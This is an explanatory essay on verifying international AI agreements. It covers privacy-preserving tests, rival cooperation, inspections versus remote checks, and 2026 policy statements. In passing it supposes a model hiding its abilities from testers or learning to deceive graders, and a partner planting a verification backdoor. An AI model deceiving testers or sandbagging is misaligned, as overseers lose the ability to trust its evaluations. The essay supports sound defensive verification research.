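Baker and colleagues judge a verification scheme by its weakest part, because a cheat needs only one gap. They recommend several overlapping layers, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Venice signatories did not include whistleblowers in their list of methods, although they wanted engineers to have a personal duty to protect the public interest.

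### Proving a claim without revealing the secrets

The signatories wanted verification methods to be "privacy-preserving", meaning that a checker can confirm a claim without seeing the model's weights or other secrets.

Suppose a regulator has a secret set of questions about biological weapons and wants to know whether a company's model can answer them. The company won't hand over the model's weights, and the regulator won't share the questions, because they are dangerous and because the company could train the model to fail them. One solution is confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test, then send the encrypted weights and questions to a protected part of the hardware. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only a result, such as "pass" or "fail". A digital signature confirms that the agreed program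 produced the result.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration of this approach by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each party kept its data private. He thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to keep out the United States or China. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A checker there could use cryptographic commitments made during the original computation to confirm that the other side had brought the right model and data. The design comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues. Trager and another co-author, Isabella Duan, signed the Venice statement.

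This works best for questions with a clear answer. A checker who sees only "pass" can't tell whether the test was any good, and a one-word result could not have conveyed the ambiguous evidence that METR had to weigh at Anthropic.

### Can rivals do the research together?

The Venice signatories wanted international teams to develop and stress-test verification methods, so that all sides would trust the methods. For a government, that could mean working on security technology with its main rival.

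In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) read the Venice statement as treating verification mechanisms as public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. But they point out that some safety tools are closely tied to AI capabilities, and that countries might keep such tools to themselves to stay ahead. Countries are probably less likely to withhold verification methods than other safety research, since a method that only one side has or trusts can't reassure the other. The co-authors came from Chinese and Western institutions, including Tsinghua and Oxford.

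*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research and rates verification and shared protocols as easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and model evaluations. Verification usually means confirming a claim that someone has already made, so the research is less likely to advance AI capabilities or uncover new secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union also set a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment, when they worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and Bengio is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of the Venice proposal.

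Bucknall and colleagues also found risks. Designing a mechanism for a rival's chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips. A partner could also insert a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that later lets it fake compliance. They suggest developing the methods in the open and paying people to find flaws. That should help, but a state that discovers a flaw may value it more than any reward.

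*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given substantial political will and some participation by the countries under scrutiny. Many of the same methods would also work for domestic regulation, so a government could use them on its own companies before any rival agrees to take part.

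## What the statements leave undecided about inspections

A government that tries these methods on its own companies will eventually want to use them on a rival, and will have to decide whether it needs to send its own inspectors. The scientists have not answered that question. The words "inspection" and "inspector" do not appear in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements. They are also missing from the organisers' and Concordia AI's summaries of the Shanghai statement, although both summaries report the call for verifiable red lines. In Oxford, IDAIS (2023) asked governments to monitor large data centres, which might involve visits, but by a country's own officials.

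The participants almost certainly knew about inspections, since *International Dialogues on AI Safety* reports that verification was a session topic in Venice. They may have disagreed about inspections or thought it too early to address them. The organisers' account gives the session topics but not the arguments.

### Two readings of the Venice text

On one reading, the Venice signatories left room for inspectors. They wanted third-party auditors to have access to a developer's "staff, systems and records", and they did not require the auditors to come from the developer's own country. They introduced their list of verification methods with "including", so the list is not exhaustive. They ended by saying that globally trusted verification methods "have allowed, and could allow again," states to commit to international agreements.

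Those agreements support either side of the argument, since some depended on visits and others did without them. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory as part of a ban on all nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The two sides settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad.

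The signatories may instead have been looking for a substitute for inspectors. They wanted research funds to concentrate on "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods". Results from audit trails and chip functions can, at least in principle, be sent abroad without a foreigner entering the building. The passage about access to staff and records also appears in a paragraph on what states should require of developers, so it most naturally describes a domestic audit.

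The wording of the Venice statement fits slightly better with the reading that privacy-preserving methods would replace inspections, because none of the methods it mentions requires a foreign visit. But a state that accepted inspections would also want these methods, to limit what inspectors could learn. The statement therefore doesn't endorse inspections or give states a reason to refuse them.

### What an inspection agreement would have to settle

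Anyone drafting such an agreement would find little help in the statements on these points:

- Who inspects: each side could send its own nationals, as in the missile treaty, or an international agency could employ the inspectors. The signatories proposed international bodies in Venice and Shanghai but did not give either of them inspectors.
- Which sites: large data centres are the obvious candidates. Chip factories and developers' offices matter too, and the signatories never set a size above which a data centre would count.
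- Who can ask for a visit: inspectors could come on a fixed schedule, or when another state suspects something. In the second case, the suspicious state may have to reveal how it found out.
- Whether the host can refuse: under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, which has no right to refuse it. In the treaty's first 25 years no member made such a demand, so even a strong right may go unused.
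- How secrets stay secret: the same treaty lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. At a chemical plant this costs the inspectors little, but at a data centre the computers are what they came to see.
- How anyone finds undeclared or military sites: the Venice signatories mentioned only declared training runs. The red lines in the Beijing statement from IDAIS apply to any AI system, which on its face includes military ones, but the signatories did not discuss access to military bases.
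- What follows a breach: the signatories proposed shutdowns and loss of market access, but they did not say who decides that a breach has happened, or what to do if the accused state denies it.

### A training run, as an illustration

As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 operations. Each chip could in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40 percent of that, or 4×10^14. The run therefore takes 2.5×10^12 chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling, the chips draw about 450 MW, roughly as much as 370,000 average American homes.

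Satellite images would show a rival the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation at a site like that, but not whether the chips were training a model or running a chatbot for users. The developer could also make the run less conspicuous by spreading it over 360 days, which would take about 80,000 chips and 113 MW. Dividing the work among ten sites would slow the run somewhat, but each site would need only about 11 MW and would not stand out among ordinary data centres.

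An audit trail would add evidence that the declared training produced the declared model, but checking it at this scale would take a lot of computing. Rerunning 60 of 1,000 segments would repeat 6 percent of the work, or about 1.7 million chip-days. That would occupy more than 19,000 trusted chips for 90 days. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed, but the developer would have to save many more intermediate versions of the model.

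Chip mechanisms could record how the machines were used. If the records show that all 320,000 chips spent the 90 days on the declared program, those chips had no time for a second run. The mechanisms would provide no records for chips that are not in the register.

A visit would help establish whether the reports come from the registered chips and whether those chips have been tampered with. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register, look for broken seals and take some chips to a laboratory. If the owner has tampered with 1 percent of the chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, though the laboratory still has to recognise the tampering. The inspectors would learn little about what the chips were running a month earlier.

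A finished model could hide its abilities from testers, and so cross the Beijing line on deception, even though the audit trail was complete, the chip reports were accurate and the seals were intact. The training record might contain a clue, such as a reward that the model could earn by misleading its graders, but that would not show that the model had learned to deceive. Together, the three methods could give testers confidence that they have the right model, but the testers would still have to detect its deception.

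### Which methods need someone on site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the options, sorts ten methods by the cooperation each needs. A state can use satellite images or customs data without asking anyone, but it needs the other state's permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Tracking chips or having them report their use depends on rules about the hardware. Baker and colleagues added technical detail in 2025, as did Harack and colleagues.

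| Method | Does a checker have to enter the site? | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power and customs records | No | States already use them for other purposes |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Not necessarily | Could start soon, if staff are willing to talk |
| Rerunning parts of a training record | No, if the data can go to a neutral data centre | Designs exist, but need testing against a state that cheats |
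| Security features inside chips | Occasionally, to look for tampering | On sale, but not secure enough against a determined state |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Yes, to install and check them | Mostly still to be built and tested |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Long experience with weapons, little with AI |

Remote methods would probably reduce the number of visits without ending them. A device that reports over a network can replace a resident inspector, but somebody has to install it, and the other side won't believe the readings unless its own experts can examine the device. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre. Instead of admitting inspectors to its own building, the developer would have to bring its model and data to one that its rival helps to run.

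Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against attack. Inspections need less new equipment, but inspectors would need an agreed procedure for examining a data centre, and developing one would also take research.

### Visits, remote checks and the rivals' consent

The main argument for inspections is that people, unlike power meters, can notice things nobody planned to measure. An inspector can ask why a room is missing from the floor plan, or why racks that are supposed to be idle are warm.

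Critics can answer that inspectors may also be spies. Knowledge of how a company connects 320,000 chips has commercial and perhaps military value. Software also changes much faster than missiles, so a developer could start a forbidden program an hour after the inspectors leave. Supporters might reply that inspectors can restrict themselves to counting chips and checking seals, and that they can stay permanently, as the Americans did at Votkinsk for thirteen years. A permanent presence addresses the timing problem but increases the risk of spying.

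In an August 2026 article, Dong argues for remote methods. Dong writes that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellite imagery and on-site inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's goodwill. For AI, however, Dong proposes tamper-evident records of what a model did, mathematical proofs about the code it writes, and cryptographic proof that an event took place, but does not mention inspectors. This proposal is very close to the substitute reading of Venice.

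These methods would miss a hidden data centre. This is a smaller problem for now, because a 450 MW site is hard to hide and an agreement could cover only the largest training runs. The problem grows as better chips and training methods reduce the size of site needed to train a dangerous model.

A more basic problem is that rivals may not accept either approach. Dong describes a stalemate in which Beijing can't separate tests built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while safety pledges without outside verification do little to reassure Washington. A country that leads in AI would fear exposing its methods, and one that is behind would fear an agreement that keeps it behind.

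Dong replies that Cold War rivals did not wait for trust, and that working checks can reduce the need for it. The history supports this, but it also shows that the process can be slow. Twenty-four years passed between the failure to agree on test-ban inspections in 1963 and the missile treaty of 1987.

### What Beijing and Washington said in 2026

In 2026, Chinese leaders spoke more about controlling AI than about letting others check it. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping called for laws and "technological monitoring, early warning, and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control, DW reported. A government can set these up domestically, without outside inspectors.

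DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, says the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. It also cautions against assuming that he shares AI safety researchers' concerns. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's top theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. If the two governments mean different things by "control", they would have to agree on a meaning before telling inspectors what to look for.

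MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gathers similar remarks, including a call for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs. The call for a stop button is a modest sign, because each country could install its own without letting anyone else see it.

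Chinese scholars have gone somewhat further than the officials. In a collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), deputy director Xiao Qian proposes more expert dialogue on frontier risks, better communication about major AI incidents, and "joint discussion" (联合讨论) of evaluation and safety testing. Discussing tests together is a smaller step than running them together, and much smaller than admitting a foreign inspector, but the two governments could plausibly do it soon.

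The new World AI Cooperation Organization is unlikely to provide inspectors whom both rivals would accept. It is based in Shanghai, and the founding members that DW names include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Brazil, but not the United States.

American officials emphasized other goals. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a speech at one of the summer's international meetings in which Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, stressed adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". Governments in general did not make safety their top priority either, let alone inspections. In the consultations before that meeting, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

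A speech by a working-level official is weak evidence of what Washington would accept in a negotiation. Xi's address, which was written for a public ceremony, is also weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. Neither speaker offered to admit foreign inspectors, but neither ruled it out.

### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its signatories addressed the United States and China by name and gave leading AI jurisdictions "a particular responsibility for coordination". Their recommendations on testing follow from their concern about attacks by non-state actors.

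The statement, as Tsinghua University published it, recommends that these jurisdictions develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate advanced models for cyberattack capabilities and the ability to assist biological misuse. The Chinese version uses 自主 ("independent" or "self-directed"), which suggests a capacity that doesn't rely on others. For biology, the signatories also wanted graded oversight, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. The authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous models so that developers would not make the important judgements alone.

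The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted these rules "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". "Compact" most likely means a binding arrangement between each government and the companies it regulates, although the word can also mean an agreement between countries. The passage mentions no parties other than governments and developers, and the Chinese translation uses 法律契约, roughly "legal contract", rather than 条约, the usual word for a treaty. The signatories did not propose that one state check whether another had enforced the rules.

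The English text uses "verification" to mean confirming users' identities and proving properties of computer code, and it does not mention red lines or audits. Its international measures are aimed at common enemies. Governments would share signs of AI-enabled attacks and coordinate the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker could use to build a pathogen. If a criminal group uses a model to attack water systems in several countries, the United States and China can warn each other without opening their laboratories to inspectors.

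Domestic testing capacity could still help with verification between states later. A government without skilled testers can't judge a rival's test results, however much access it gets. Testers could also practise on a rival's open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download them. The London signatories' recommendation is consistent with this argument, though they did not make it.

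The London text does not mention verification between states, but the scientists may not have dropped the idea. They had met to discuss misuse by non-state actors, and inspecting another government's data centres is not an obvious remedy for that. One of the two organisers was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, had co-written research on verification between states the year before. The signatories also described the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning about later risks, including loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI, the danger that most of the Beijing red lines address.
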